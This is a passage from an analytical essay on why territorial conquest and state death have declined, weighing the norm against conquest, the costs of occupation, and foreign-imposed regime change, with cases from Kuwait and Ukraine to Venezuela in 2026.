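The year 1928 fits worst, since Italy, Germany and Japan made their largest conquests in the following fourteen years. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that those conquests didn't last. By their count, which O'Mahoney reports, nearly all the transfers of territory between 1929 and 1949 that other states refused to recognise were later reversed. But most of those transfers were made by countries that lost the Second World War, and Allied armies reversed them. The Soviet Union was on the winning side, and it kept eastern Poland, which it had invaded in 1939, and part of East Prussia. Other governments mostly came to accept these gains, so the count of unrecognised transfers excludes them. The finding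 may be better evidence that the war's losers had to give land back than that illegal conquests failed.

The behaviour of victors after 1945 is better evidence for a norm against taking territory. In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan and helped Bangladesh become independent, but it didn't annex Bangladesh and returned most of the land it had captured in West Pakistan. Fear of starting a war can't easily explain this restraint, because India had already won the war. But India might have held back because it feared another war or the difficulty of governing millions of hostile people.

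O'Mahoney cites a study of peace accords that suggests such restraint became normal. Where one side had captured territory, fewer than 5 percent of accords before 1919 restored the pre-war borders, compared with over 90 percent after 1970. But the post-1970 figure is probably based on few cases, because formal peace agreements between states have become rare.

Lemke's *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* finds that recognised states in the developing world became no safer after 1945. This is hard to reconcile with any account that relies on a norm, though his broad definition of state death may hide some improvement.

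### A rule about land or a rule about war?

Altman and O'Mahoney agree more than their titles suggest. Altman accepts that there may be a norm against aggression, and O'Mahoney thinks the important change was that war became an illegitimate way to settle disputes. But Altman treats the small seizures that have continued since 1945 as evidence that states don't much mind taking land. O'Mahoney argues that we should expect such seizures when war itself is illegitimate, because governments will then choose actions that look as little like war as possible, such as occupying an empty island.

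Small seizures can't settle the matter, because a government that only feared the cost of war would also choose the empty island. O'Mahoney therefore looks at how states behave when they do fight:

| Practice | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with a formal declaration | About 65% (19th century) | 9% (after 1945) |
| Wars between states that ended in a peace treaty | Over 70% (before 1950) | 15% (after 1950) |

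Fazal finds that no state has declared war since 1972. Two other scholars, who don't count domestic declarations of emergency, find no declarations since 1945. Governments have sought other ways to justify going to war. Fazal finds that in wars since 1945, 47 percent of participants sought authorisation from the Security Council, notified it that they were acting in self-defence, or did both.

O'Mahoney explains the decline of peace treaties by comparing conquest to theft. A thief can hold stolen goods but doesn't own them, because other people don't accept theft as a source of ownership. If other states likewise refuse to accept that victory gives a right to land, a treaty can't make the victor the recognized owner, so there's little point in signing one. The loser can also now stop fighting without agreeing to anything, and hope that other countries will help it later.

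He illustrates this with two Japanese attacks on China. In an 1895 peace treaty, Japan won Taiwan, the Pescadores Islands, part of southern Manchuria and 200 million taels of silver. Russia, Germany and France made Japan give up the Manchurian territory for another 30 million taels, but only because they wanted to expand in the area themselves. They did not object to a victor dictating terms. In 1932, after the American and League declarations, Japan and China signed an armistice but no treaty transferring territory.

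Non-recognition changed the legal form of the conquest, but Japan held Manchuria for another thirteen years, until the Soviet army invaded in 1945.

The treaties states have signed since 1945 also fit the theory. Fazal's data include seven, and according to O'Mahoney each either dealt only with matters between the two sides or relied on outside support. The 1979 treaty between Egypt and Israel had an American guarantee and returned the Sinai to Egypt. Ethiopia and Eritrea agreed in 2000 to let a neutral commission draw their border.

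Altman's account does not easily explain these numbers, because they describe wars that states had already decided to fight. A winner that cared only about the cost of war would still want a signed title to its gains. Another explanation, from Fazal, is that governments avoid declarations of war and peace treaties so as not to admit they are bound by the laws of war. O'Mahoney replies that this tactic doesn't work. Russia never declared war on Ukraine, and the International Criminal Court still issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin's arrest. But leaders might use the tactic because they hope it will work.

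O'Mahoney makes a good case that the illegitimacy of war changed how states describe wars and end them. It's less clear that it reduced how much they conquer, since states could stop signing treaties and still take as much land as before. His theory also fits very different outcomes. It can explain restraint as avoiding a forbidden act, seizing a reef as choosing an ambiguous one, and seizing a province and calling this liberation as relabelling a forbidden one. It's hard to think of much that would count against the theory other than an openly declared conquest that most countries then accepted as lawful.

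### How often do other states object?

Non-recognition can only deter a conqueror who expects it. O'Mahoney found 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which states considered refusing to recognise the results of force, and the refusal lasted in ten. The Jerusalem Center reports that the United Nations condemned fewer than a third of the conquests since the Second World War, and that other states openly accepted conquests about as often as they condemned them. It concludes that fear of non-recognition probably has little influence on decisions to conquer.

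A low rate of condemnation is compatible with a strong deterrent effect or with none. If governments give up the conquests that would cause the most outrage, the ones that still happen will be those they expected to get away with. Similarly, a speed camera might catch few drivers because most slow down near it.

When other states do refuse recognition, they can cause economic harm. Only Turkey recognises the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, which can't trade directly with the European Union as a result. Turkey has accepted these consequences for half a century.

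### Do treaties reduce conflict over land?

Treaties allow a more systematic test because researchers can record what each state has promised. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory* (Hensel, Allison and Khanani, 2009) distinguishes treaties that ban only the forcible taking of land, such as the League Covenant, from those that commit members to respect each other's territorial integrity in general, such as many later regional agreements. The general commitments were associated with less armed conflict over territory, while bans on forcible gains alone were associated with more.

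Treaties that ban force probably don't provoke fighting. Most of the early treaties were of this kind, so they were in effect during the 1930s, and states under threat have more reason to sign such promises than safe ones do. A narrow ban also doesn't settle the underlying dispute. A government can sign it and still claim its neighbour's province, which is harder to reconcile with a general promise.

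*The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims* (Hensel and Frederick, 2017) found some support for this second explanation in claims made between 1816 and 2001. States made fewer new claims when general promises were more common around the world, but more when narrow bans were more common. General promises also made claims less likely to end by military action, but had no clear effect on whether states threatened or used force over them. If the norm works, it seems to do so by discouraging new claims and making military victory less likely to settle them, while threats and skirmishes continue.

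Settling a territorial dispute may prevent more fighting than promising not to fight over it. Stanford FSI's *Claims, treaties, and resolution of territorial disputes* describes Kenneth Schultz and Jennifer Jones's study of 141 pairs of states that had clashed over territory. Ninety-four of the pairs legally committed to resolving their dispute, and two-thirds of the resulting treaties were never followed by another armed clash over the same land, though some of those pairs had presumably tired of the dispute before they signed.

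The 2009 study also found that the norm's strongest effects came from pressure by other states that had accepted it, rather than from the signatures of the two rivals. Fazal and O'Mahoney would expect this, but it's the hardest result to interpret. General promises spread mainly from the mid-1960s onwards, as did trade, nuclear arsenals and much else, so a measure of worldwide support for the norm could reflect any of these. Comparing pairs of states avoids some of this problem. Hensel and Frederick found that claims were less likely to end by force when the two rivals had themselves made general promises to each other, but rivals willing to sign the same treaty may have been less hostile to begin with.

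### Was 1945 really the start?

Goettlich argues that the use of force was restrained even before the twentieth century. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the great powers presumed that no state should change borders on its own, and they met in congresses to approve or revise the changes that did occur. They protested when Prussia took land in 1864 and 1871. Bismarck annexed Alsace-Lorraine from France only after arranging for France to attack first, which made the annexation look like a penalty for aggression. The old "right of conquest" gave a state authority over land it had already conquered but did not permit it to start a conquest, and jurists on the European continent were evenly divided over whether the right existed.

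Goettlich points out that European empires left each other's colonies alone, and argues that the modern rule against taking territory replaced an older one that applied only among "civilised" states. Hathaway and Shapiro describe the old order as the complete opposite of the new. Goettlich's evidence is a serious problem for any account in which the rule appeared without precedent in 1928 or 1945. It is weaker evidence that the older restraint was strong inside Europe, where Prussia kept its conquests despite protests.

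If Goettlich is right, the main change was in who the rule covered. It did not protect Ashanti or Punjab from European states, but it has covered Ghana and Pakistan as members of the United Nations. This fits Methfessel's emphasis on Asian and African governments, which had the most to gain from a rule with no test of "civilisation".

Nuclear weapons and American power could have produced much of the decline without any norm. Methfessel notes that in Europe, nuclear deterrence prevented open war between East and West, while membership of the same alliance kept disputes between allies from escalating. This explains little about Africa, where borders hardly moved even though most states had neither nuclear weapons nor a formal superpower ally. American power reached further, but in West Papua the United States favoured a transfer of land under threat when it had something to gain. Fazal treats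 American power as part of the norm, so the two are very hard to separate. In the years after 1928, the norm had no committed enforcer and failed badly. There has been no period without an enforcer since, so we can't tell whether the norm has become strong enough to survive alone.

### What the rule is worth to a weak state

If Fazal is right, a state that falls behind is safe as long as a stronger state will enforce the rule for it. Kuwait got that help within months, but Timor-Leste waited 24 years, even though the same rule applied. Fazal observes that a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but none formed to drive Russia out of Ukraine in 2022, and that Russia, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons.

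Altman's account is less comforting for a state that lags militarily. If attackers are restrained mainly by the risk of war, they risk less by attacking a country that can't fight back, unless other states would fight for it. The parts of its territory with no residents or soldiers would be the most exposed.

In O'Mahoney's view, illegality protects a state by making its land less valuable to a conqueror. Let *V* be the land's value to the conqueror if every country accepts the conquest, and let *a* be the share of that value that depends on other countries' cooperation, through trade, loans or investment. If no country recognizes the conquest, the value falls to (1 − *a*)*V*. A commercial port might lose most of its value, while a reef wanted as a lookout post loses almost none. The rule therefore gives the least protection to the places that states now seize most often.

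In the earlier model of rivalry, enforcement lowers *p*, the chance that a rival exploits a state's weakness. Non-recognition lowers *p* only a little, but it can reduce *L*, the loss, by preserving the chance of getting the country back. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and all three regained their independence in 1991, 35 years after Konstantin Päts, Estonia's president at the time of the annexation, died in Soviet custody.

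## Has conquest become too costly to be worth it?

Conquest may have declined simply because it stopped paying. A conqueror's profit is roughly

*profit* = *E* − *W* − *H*,

where *E* is the wealth it extracts from the conquered country, *W* is the cost of winning the war, including any punishment by other states, and *H* is the cost of holding the country afterwards. Some governments conquer for security or prestige and will accept a loss, but even they have to pay *W* and *H*.

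Carl Kaysen, an American economist, argued in "Is War Obsolete?" (1990) that *E* has fallen. When most wealth came from land, whoever took the land got the wealth. Modern economies depend more on the skills and effort of their people, who may refuse to work for an invader.

### What Germany got out of France

The German occupation of France is a serious problem for this argument. Between 1940 and 1944 France paid Germany 479 billion francs, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, and Germany also took French workers, coal and oil. The reparations Germany paid from 1923 to 1931 came to 83 percent of one year's output, and France paid much more in half the time. Much of the burden was debt. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White estimate in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* that funding the payments required the French to consume 16 percent less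 for twenty years.

*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) uses this case and several others to argue that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can exploit an industrial society. Resistance depends on what the occupier does to people who resist, and most people decide to cooperate. France fits this description. *The Long Shadow of Vichy* (White) attributes the steady flow of resources to collaboration by the French elite and acquiescence by most of the population.

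Liberman even thinks modernisation helps the conqueror, because a rich country has more to take, people who no longer grow their own food can't easily refuse to work, and cameras and databases help the police more than the resistance. He considers it conservative to count a conquered country as worth half as much, economically, as a committed ally. Suppose a country with an economy of 100 spends 40 on war and captures an economy of 50. If it can mobilise the captured economy at half the rate of its own, it can spend another 10 on war, a quarter more than before.

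But Liberman leaves *W* out. He accepts that conquest usually doesn't pay once we count the cost of the fighting and the reactions of other states.

### Would it work on a modern economy?

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that Liberman's cases are typical. Liberman could study only countries that a conqueror had subdued, and a population that gives up easily in war may also resist little under occupation. Germany never had the chance to extract wealth from Britain, where it might have met much more resistance.

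Liberman's only case after 1945, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, is his weakest. The Soviet Union took a lot from East Germany just after the war, but later it subsidised its satellites. A RAND study that Brooks cites put the cost of the whole Soviet empire at up to 3 percent of Soviet output in 1980, with nearly two-thirds going to Eastern Europe. A 1988 report to the Soviet premier put the subsidy at $17 billion a year. Liberman replies that the satellites spent more than this on their armies, which served Soviet purposes. Brooks doubts that those armies would have fought well for Moscow, which had invaded two of the countries.

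Brooks's main argument is that advanced economies have changed so much that a conqueror would get less from them even if nobody resisted:

- **Skilled workers are hard to seize or supervise.** Some would flee, and many machines are of little use without the people trained to run them. A guard can see whether a miner is digging but not whether an engineer is thinking.
- **Innovation needs investors who trust the government.** A conqueror can't credibly promise not to confiscate their profits, so they would invest elsewhere.
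- **Production is spread over many countries.** An invader might capture a factory that makes car transmissions but not the engines or bodies. It could sell the transmissions, but foreign buyers would soon look for a safer supplier.
- **Firms develop technology jointly with foreign partners.** The conqueror would get only part of the technology, and bombing might destroy partners that its own firms rely on.

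Money is also easier to move than it was in 1940. When Iraqi troops searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks in 1990, the deposits had already left the country electronically. Brooks argues in *Producing Security* (2005) that now the location of multinational companies' production matters more for security than trade does.

A conqueror that captured Taiwan's chip factories intact today, for example, might still be unable to run them for long, because they depend on Dutch machines, American software and thousands of experienced engineers.

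Liberman's evidence comes from real occupations, but of economies based on coal, steel and farming. Brooks reasons about economies that nobody has conquered, and he says that none of his arguments is decisive alone. He is probably right about Taiwan or the Netherlands. But the changes he describes mostly came after 1970 and mainly affected the richest countries, so they can't explain why conquest fell in 1945 or why so few poor states have been destroyed since.

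They also don't apply to oil wells, which can't be moved abroad and don't depend on innovation to produce. Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues argue in *Productive Pacifists* (2020) that governments that get their income from land and natural resources still have a strong economic motive for conquest, while those that get it from production have much less. They find that less resource-dependent and more developed states make fewer territorial claims. But many resource-dependent states are also autocracies, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their income, and most claims never lead to an invasion.

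### Winning can be the cheap part

In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, thought it illogical that holding the country could take as many troops as winning the war. The invasion force reached Baghdad in about three weeks with few losses, but American troops then fought insurgents for most of the next eight years.

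Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, by contrast, failed to take Kyiv. The fighting since then has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of Russian soldiers, and Russia holds about a fifth of the country. Against a state with nuclear weapons, *W* could include the loss of the attacker's own cities.

*W* depends heavily on the defender's army, so *W* is lower when that army lags behind the attacker's. Iraq's army was far behind the American one and lost quickly. *H* depends much more on the population, whose willingness to resist has little to do with how modern its army was.

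### Why holding a country became harder

A conqueror in 1700 could often replace the ruler and keep the local nobles and tax collectors. Most peasants had little say in government and no strong reason to prefer one distant king to another. Schools, newspapers and conscription later taught ordinary people to think of the state as theirs. Mass politics gave them parties and unions that could organise resistance after the government fell. Cheap rifles and explosives made even a few determined people dangerous, so an occupier had to guard bridges, police stations and supply convoys.

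Military planners often use a ratio of 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 residents. James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, popularised it in 1995 with examples such as Malaya and Northern Ireland, and the US Army adopted it as a rough minimum for fighting insurgents. The table applies this ratio and two lower ones to a country of 40 million people, about the population of Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. The last column is based on each soldier spending one year in three in the occupied country.

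| Situation | Troops per 1,000 residents | Troops in the country | Total force needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policing of a peaceful population | 2 | 80,000 | 240,000 |
| Japan at the start of the American occupation | about 6 | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| Active insurgency | 20 | 800,000 | 2.4 million |

The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, so it couldn't meet the highest requirement without a draft or a lot of local help. Russia invaded Ukraine with fewer than 200,000 troops, or under 5 per 1,000 residents. That force could have been enough only if most Ukrainians had accepted the result.

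The ratio is a weak guide, though. Quinlivan based it on a handful of cases, and analysts disagree about whether to count local police and militias. In a 2011 study of 171 counterinsurgency campaigns, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found that larger forces did only slightly better and that no ratio reliably brought success. The number of troops needed also depends on how much resistance they face. Germany could hold France with relatively few men because French officials and police handled much of the administration and policing.

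Even so, we can use it to estimate when an occupation might pay. Suppose the country of 40 million produces $5,000 per person, or $200 billion a year, and the conqueror takes a quarter of that, or $50 billion. With 800,000 troops, the conqueror breaks even if each soldier costs $62,500 a year. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan cost several times as much, but a poor country's conscripts might cost much less. Coe and Markowitz's *Crude Calculations* (2021) makes a related point about opportunity cost. A soldier on patrol could be working at home, and that work is worth more in a more productive economy. This helps explain why rich countries have little to gain from conquest, even though they have the strongest armies.

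### How often do occupations succeed?

In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) judged 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars by whether they achieved enough to justify their cost. Seven succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen failed. He expanded the study into a 2008 book covering 26 cases, according to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*.

Six of the seven successes came at the end of the Second World War, when people in countries such as West Germany and Japan needed help to rebuild and feared the Soviet Union as much as the Americans did. Edelstein argues that an occupation needs years to work, but a long stay provokes nationalist resistance and makes voters at home impatient. An occupier has more time if it shares an enemy with the population or makes a believable promise to leave. Where the population needed no help with rebuilding, eleven of thirteen occupations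 failed.

Edelstein counted only occupations in which the occupier intended to leave. He left out annexations, colonies and wartime conquests such as the German occupation of France, so his failure rate doesn't measure how often conquest fails. Unlike the occupiers he studied, a conqueror can't promise to leave, which is a clear disadvantage. But it may be more patient, and people who expect it to stay forever have more reason to accept its rule.

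Armies may also have become worse at defeating insurgents. States usually defeated them in the nineteenth century but did so much less often in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, attribute this to mechanisation. A nineteenth-century army took food and fodder from the countryside, so its soldiers dealt with villagers constantly and got to know them. A mechanised army gets fuel and food from the rear and travels in vehicles. Its soldiers know less about the people around them, so they find it harder to tell insurgents from everyone else and make new enemies when they attack the wrong people.

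Lyall and Wilson tested this on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that more mechanised armies were less likely to win. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq, and the less mechanised one did better. But nationalism, cheap weapons and foreign aid to rebels spread in the same decades as trucks and tanks, so they could also explain the result across the 286 insurgencies. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed from 1989 to 2016. This fits Lyall and Wilson's account poorly, because mechanised armies might be expected to kill more civilians if they are bad at telling them from insurgents. Mechanisation also makes armies better at fighting, which perhaps cancels out this effect.

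If Lyall and Wilson are right, a modern army lowers *W* and raises *H*. The invasion of Iraq is a good example of both.

### Harsh occupiers that stayed

The Soviet Union held the Baltic states for about half a century. Guerrillas fought Soviet rule from the forests until the early 1950s. In March 1949 alone, the Soviets deported roughly 90,000 people, many of them from the families and villages that supported the guerrillas. They also moved in workers from elsewhere, and Latvians fell from about three-quarters of Latvia's population before the war to barely half in 1989. China crushed a large revolt in Tibet in 1959 and has governed Tibet ever since.

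The Baltic and Tibetan populations were tiny compared with those of the Soviet Union and China. The Baltic states had about 6 million people in 1940, so the standard ratio of 20 soldiers per 1,000 people implies an occupying force of 120,000, and the Soviet army had millions. Tibet would have required perhaps 25,000. Neither the Soviet Union nor China had to worry much about voters who wanted the soldiers home.

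EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond Forcible Relocation* (2026) describes how Russia is offering its citizens cheap mortgages, jobs and tax benefits to settle in occupied Ukraine. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupier from transferring its own civilians into occupied territory, and the International Court of Justice, ruling on Israel's settlements, has held that this includes encouraging them to move. Such policies can still work despite the ruling. The number of Israeli settlers in the occupied Palestinian territories rose from over 400,000 in 2004 to 700,000 in 2024. Settlers make the territory's population more loyal to the occupier, as does the flight of people who oppose it.

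These cases show that a determined government can hold a small neighbouring population for decades, but they are weaker evidence that doing so is profitable. Russia is paying people to live in the land it took, and the Soviet Union ended up subsidising much of its empire.

### Which conquests do these costs rule out?

The cost of holding land rises with the number of people on it. It is enormous for a country of 40 million and almost nothing for an empty reef, which can explain why states gave up conquering large countries but went on seizing islets and border posts. Altman found that conquest attempts shifted towards places with no residents, as we would expect if governments were avoiding *H* as well as war.

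Rising costs explain the timing of the decline in conquest less well. Nationalism, cheap weapons and mechanised armies all spread before 1945, yet Germany and Japan still conquered large territories, and Germany profited from occupying France for four years. Rising costs should have produced a gradual decline. The end of the European empires fits that pattern better, since Britain and France gave up most of their colonies over about twenty years, often after expensive wars.

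Small, rich countries are the hardest cases for the view that conquest is no longer worth it. Kuwait had about 2 million people in 1990, so at the standard ratio of 20 troops per 1,000 residents, Iraq would have needed roughly 40,000 of its million or so soldiers to hold it. Kuwait's oil was easy to extract and its army was easy to beat, so nothing about the country itself made conquering it unprofitable. Iraq lost Kuwait because other countries sent more than half a million soldiers to take it back.

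## What can a stronger state still do to a weaker one without absorbing it?

Occupying a hostile country takes huge numbers of troops. A stronger state can often get much of what it wants with far fewer troops by replacing the leader, leaving the borders alone and letting local officials keep running the country.

A stronger state can remove a weaker state's effective leader, by force or coercion, and leave the state formally sovereign. Alexander Downes calls this foreign-imposed regime change in *Catastrophic Success* (2021). He includes invasions, foreign-backed coups and threats that make a leader resign. He also includes restorations, as in 1823, when France invaded Spain and gave King Ferdinand VII back his absolute power.

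The rule against taking territory doesn't forbid any of this. Fazal wrote soon after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine that if Russia only installed a puppet government in Kyiv, it would not challenge the norm against territorial conquest.

### Did regime change replace conquest?

Downes lists 120 successful removals between 1816 and 2008. *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, an account of his work by the campaign group World BEYOND War, gives the totals by country. The United States took part in 33, Britain and the Soviet Union in 16 each, Prussia or Germany in 14, and France in 11. Guatemala took part in eight, so a state needn't be a great power to overthrow a weaker neighbour.

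Other definitions give much higher totals. An article on the History News Network counts at least 41 times that the United States changed a government within a century in Latin America alone. American troops, agents or paid locals carried out 17 of these changes. Local actors led the other 24, but the author judges that those governments would probably have survived without American hostility.

We can only roughly split Downes's total of 120 cases at 1945. About fifteen clear cases fall between 1946 and 2008, from Iran in 1953 to Iraq in 2003. Adding those where historians dispute how much the foreign power mattered, such as Chile in 1973, might bring the number to 35. The table assigns the rest to the earlier period. It also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as state deaths.

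| | 1816–1945 | 1946–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders removed by foreign powers | 85–105 | 15–35 |
| Removals per decade | 6.5–8.1 | 2.4–5.6 |
| Yearly chance of a removal, per state | 1.5–1.9% | 0.17–0.40% |
| Yearly chance of violent state death | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The earlier removal rate is probably a little too high, because the state-years come from the Correlates of War list, which didn't yet include some early victims, such as Honduras.

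Fazal argues that after 1945 states generally interfered in other countries without trying to redraw their borders. The rate of foreign-imposed regime change fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level, so regime change did not replace conquest case for case. Violent state death fell further, which made regime change more common relative to it. Before 1946, foreign powers removed about three leaders for every state that died violently, and afterwards they removed between four and nine.

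States also tended to overthrow foreign governments in the same periods that they conquered countries. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, dated the end of more than 1,900 political regimes. The share that ended through interstate war peaked around the Napoleonic wars and again around the end of the Second World War, when armies were also overrunning whole countries. But that category misses foreign-backed coups, which are hard to classify. Their dataset records one Iranian regime ending with the British and Soviet invasion of 1941 and another with the CIA-backed coup of 1953, while a rival dataset records a single regime from 1925 to 1979.

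Fazal's argument looks stronger if we count failed attempts as well as successful ones. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke found 64 covert and six overt American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. That is about 1.3 attempts a year for every 100 states in the world, by one country alone, though most of the covert attempts failed. According to the encyclopedia article *Regime change*, the political scientist Michael Poznansky argues that governments began to hide such operations once international law prohibited intervention. There is no comparable count of failed attempts before 1945, so we can't tell whether attempts became more common or only more secret.

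### Which leaders are at risk?

Strong states sometimes overthrow weak leaders, even though such leaders should be easy to threaten. Melissa Willard-Foster examined 133 regime changes over more than two hundred years to explain why. Her answer, as the University of Vermont's *Toppling Foreign Governments* (2019) summarises it, is that leaders who are weak both at home and militarily seem harder to coerce than to overthrow. A president whose rivals would use any concession against him has good reason to refuse one. Those rivals may also offer to give the foreign power what it wants in return for help in taking over.

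This supports the idea that rivals punish military weakness, but it also means they are more likely to do so when a government is weak at home. Two governments with equally outdated armies can face very different risks if only one has a strong domestic opposition.

A leader's policies also affect whether a stronger state tries to remove them. *Causes of Foreign-Imposed Regime Change*, by Villa, Arnon and Reiter, covers American attempts from 1947 to 1989. They propose that a major power looks for signs that a government may be about to leave its camp or join an adversary's, and that seizing foreign companies' property was one such sign. Iran had nationalised its British-owned oil industry two years before the 1953 coup. Guatemala had taken land from the American-owned United Fruit Company before the 1954 coup. Better weapons would have done little to protect either government, because Iranian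 officers carried out the first coup and Guatemalan officers refused to defend their president against the second.

### When is a removal also a state death?

| Case | Removed leader | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1956 | Imre Nagy, whom Hungary executed in 1958 | János Kádár led a pro-Soviet government until 1988 |
| Cambodia, 1979 | Pol Pot, who escaped to the Thai border | Vietnamese troops stayed for about ten years |
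| Afghanistan, 2001 | Mullah Omar, who died in hiding in 2013 | Hamid Karzai's interim government took office that December |
| Iraq, 2003 | Saddam Hussein, whom Iraq hanged in 2006 | An American-led authority governed until June 2004 |

Of these four, Fazal counts only Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, presumably because an occupied country doesn't control its own foreign policy. That reasoning fits Iraq better than Afghanistan, where Karzai's government took office less than six weeks after the Taliban fled Kabul.

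Cambodia is hard to classify because Vietnam controlled it more tightly than the United States controlled Afghanistan, but installed a Cambodian government within days of taking the capital, so the country was never formally without its own government. Whether a defeated state counts as dead can therefore depend on how quickly the invader finds local people to put in charge. Counting Cambodia would raise the number of violent state deaths since 1945 from four to five.

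### Venezuela in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro (Socialist Voice, *Venezuela Under Imperialist Control*, 2026). They flew him to New York to face drug charges. The United States said it intended to govern the country. *Can the US 'run' Venezuela?* (Toft, 2026) called this "a governance trap of its own making".

But it left most of Maduro's government in place. Delcy Rodríguez, his vice-president, became acting president, and in February she received the American energy secretary at the presidential palace. In July the New York Times reported that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, had been acting as Venezuela's de facto ruler for several months, according to Alaska Native News' *Experts Appalled at Report of Marco Rubio Acting as Venezuela ‘Viceroy’* (2026).

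Opponents of the intervention call this an occupation. Acuña (2026), in *The US May Not Have Troops on the Ground*, argues that Rodríguez's government is occupied even without soldiers. Elías Jaua, a vice-president under Hugo Chávez, called Venezuela a country administered by an occupying power in an interview with Salgado (2026), in *Venezuela*. The word "occupied" is partly a political accusation, but if the report about Rubio is right, American control goes well beyond ordinary influence.

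Venezuela is alive by Fazal's definition because it has not formally handed its foreign policy to another state. The United States also seems to want Venezuela to sign a status-of-forces agreement, a treaty that sets the legal terms on which foreign troops stay in a country. World Socialist Web Site's *US military launches new strikes on Venezuelan soil* (2026) reported in November that the State Department was seeking one, and that a drone strike in the state of Apure, carried out with American drones and intelligence, had killed at least 23 people. Such an agreement requires the host government's consent, so asking for one treats Venezuela as a sovereign state, however little freedom its government has to refuse.

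Lawyers disagree about what to call such an arrangement. In *Puppet Sovereigns and Occupation by Proxy*, Vishchyk and Pizzi (2026) consider whether a foreign power can occupy a country by controlling a local government that used to be legitimate. The answer matters because an occupier has to respect the country's existing laws as far as possible and may use public assets such as oil fields but not sell them. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, it also can't escape its duties to the population by making a deal with the local authorities.

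International courts have sometimes held states responsible for territory that they controlled through local armed groups. This reasoning is harder to apply when a state works through an existing government, which can claim to consent on behalf of its people. If that consent always ruled out an occupation, a foreign power could capture a president, frighten his deputy into obedience and owe the population nothing. But if heavy pressure were enough to make an occupation, many countries with client governments would count as occupied. Denmark's elected government stayed in office for more than three years after the German invasion of 1940, and nobody doubts that the country was occupied, but Germany had troops throughout it and was not relying on pressure alone.

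### Concessions without a new leader

A stronger state can use threats to change a weaker state's policy while leaving its government in place. After the Second World War, Finland kept its democracy and its army, but it turned down American Marshall Plan aid in 1947 to avoid offending the Soviet Union and signed a defence treaty with Moscow the next year. Finland never formally gave up control of its foreign policy, so no list of state deaths includes it, but for decades its leaders had to consider the Soviet reaction before making any important security decision.

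Victors can impose terms more openly when they have troops in the country. *To Dictate the Peace* examines 137 military occupations that followed wars between states from 1815 to 2003, and how the burden of the terms affected the results. Defeated governments may keep some power to bargain. Japanese politicians resisted American demands about the political system, economic stabilisation and rearmament, even though Japan had surrendered unconditionally. Governments also make quiet concessions to avoid war. Nobody has a reliable count of these, but they could easily be the most common penalty for weakness.

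### What the intervener gets

Regime change sometimes removes a military threat. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, found that peace after ceasefires between 1914 and 2001 lasted longer when the war had ended in foreign-imposed regime change. The effect faded with time if the victor had installed a puppet, but not if it had installed a democracy. E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* cites Germany, Italy and Japan after 1945 as examples.

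Foreign-imposed regime change rarely produces democracy. Monten and Downes, in *Forced to Be Free?*, examined seventy regime changes in the twentieth century and found that sponsoring elections and other reforms worked only in countries that already had a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and experience of representative government. Few of the countries that foreign powers are likely to target have all three.

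Downes and O'Rourke (2016) found in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that regime change damages relations between the intervener and its target more often than it improves them. In one of their cases, Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila take power in the Congo in 1997. He ordered foreign troops out the following year, and within days both countries were supporting a new rebellion against him.

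These findings conflict less than they appear to. Lo and colleagues studied only the aftermath of wars between states, in which the loser's army had often collapsed. Downes and O'Rourke studied regime change more generally, including coups that leave the target's army intact. Germany's total defeat may have contributed as much to the long peace after 1945 as its new constitution did.

Downes explains the failures partly by the new leader's need to satisfy both a foreign sponsor and the public. Obeying the sponsor makes the leader look like a traitor at home, but refusing may end the sponsor's support. Downes finds that regime change makes both civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely.

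Invasion can also lead to an insurgency if the defeated army scatters and keeps its weapons. Crooked Timber's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work* quotes Downes on Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge escaped to remote hideouts near the border and spent a decade fighting the Vietnamese and the government they had installed. Former Ba'athist soldiers did something similar in Iraq. Foreign powers tend to overthrow governments that are already in trouble, though, so some of these countries might have had civil wars anyway.

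### What leaders stand to lose

The leaders who decide how much to spend on the army and what to let machines do may care more about their own survival than the state's. Saddam Hussein lost his office, his freedom and then his life, while Iraq kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations.

Hein Goemans argues in *War and Punishment* (2000) that the fate leaders expect after a defeat affects how they fight. A secure dictator can often survive a small loss by repressing opponents, and a democratic leader who loses office usually faces no further punishment. Leaders of regimes in between, which exclude much of the population from power but can't fully repress it, risk exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat. If a small loss and a disastrous one bring the same punishment, such a leader does better to keep fighting while there is any chance of winning. Goemans uses this to explain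 why Germany's rulers didn't seek a moderate peace in the First World War as their prospects worsened.

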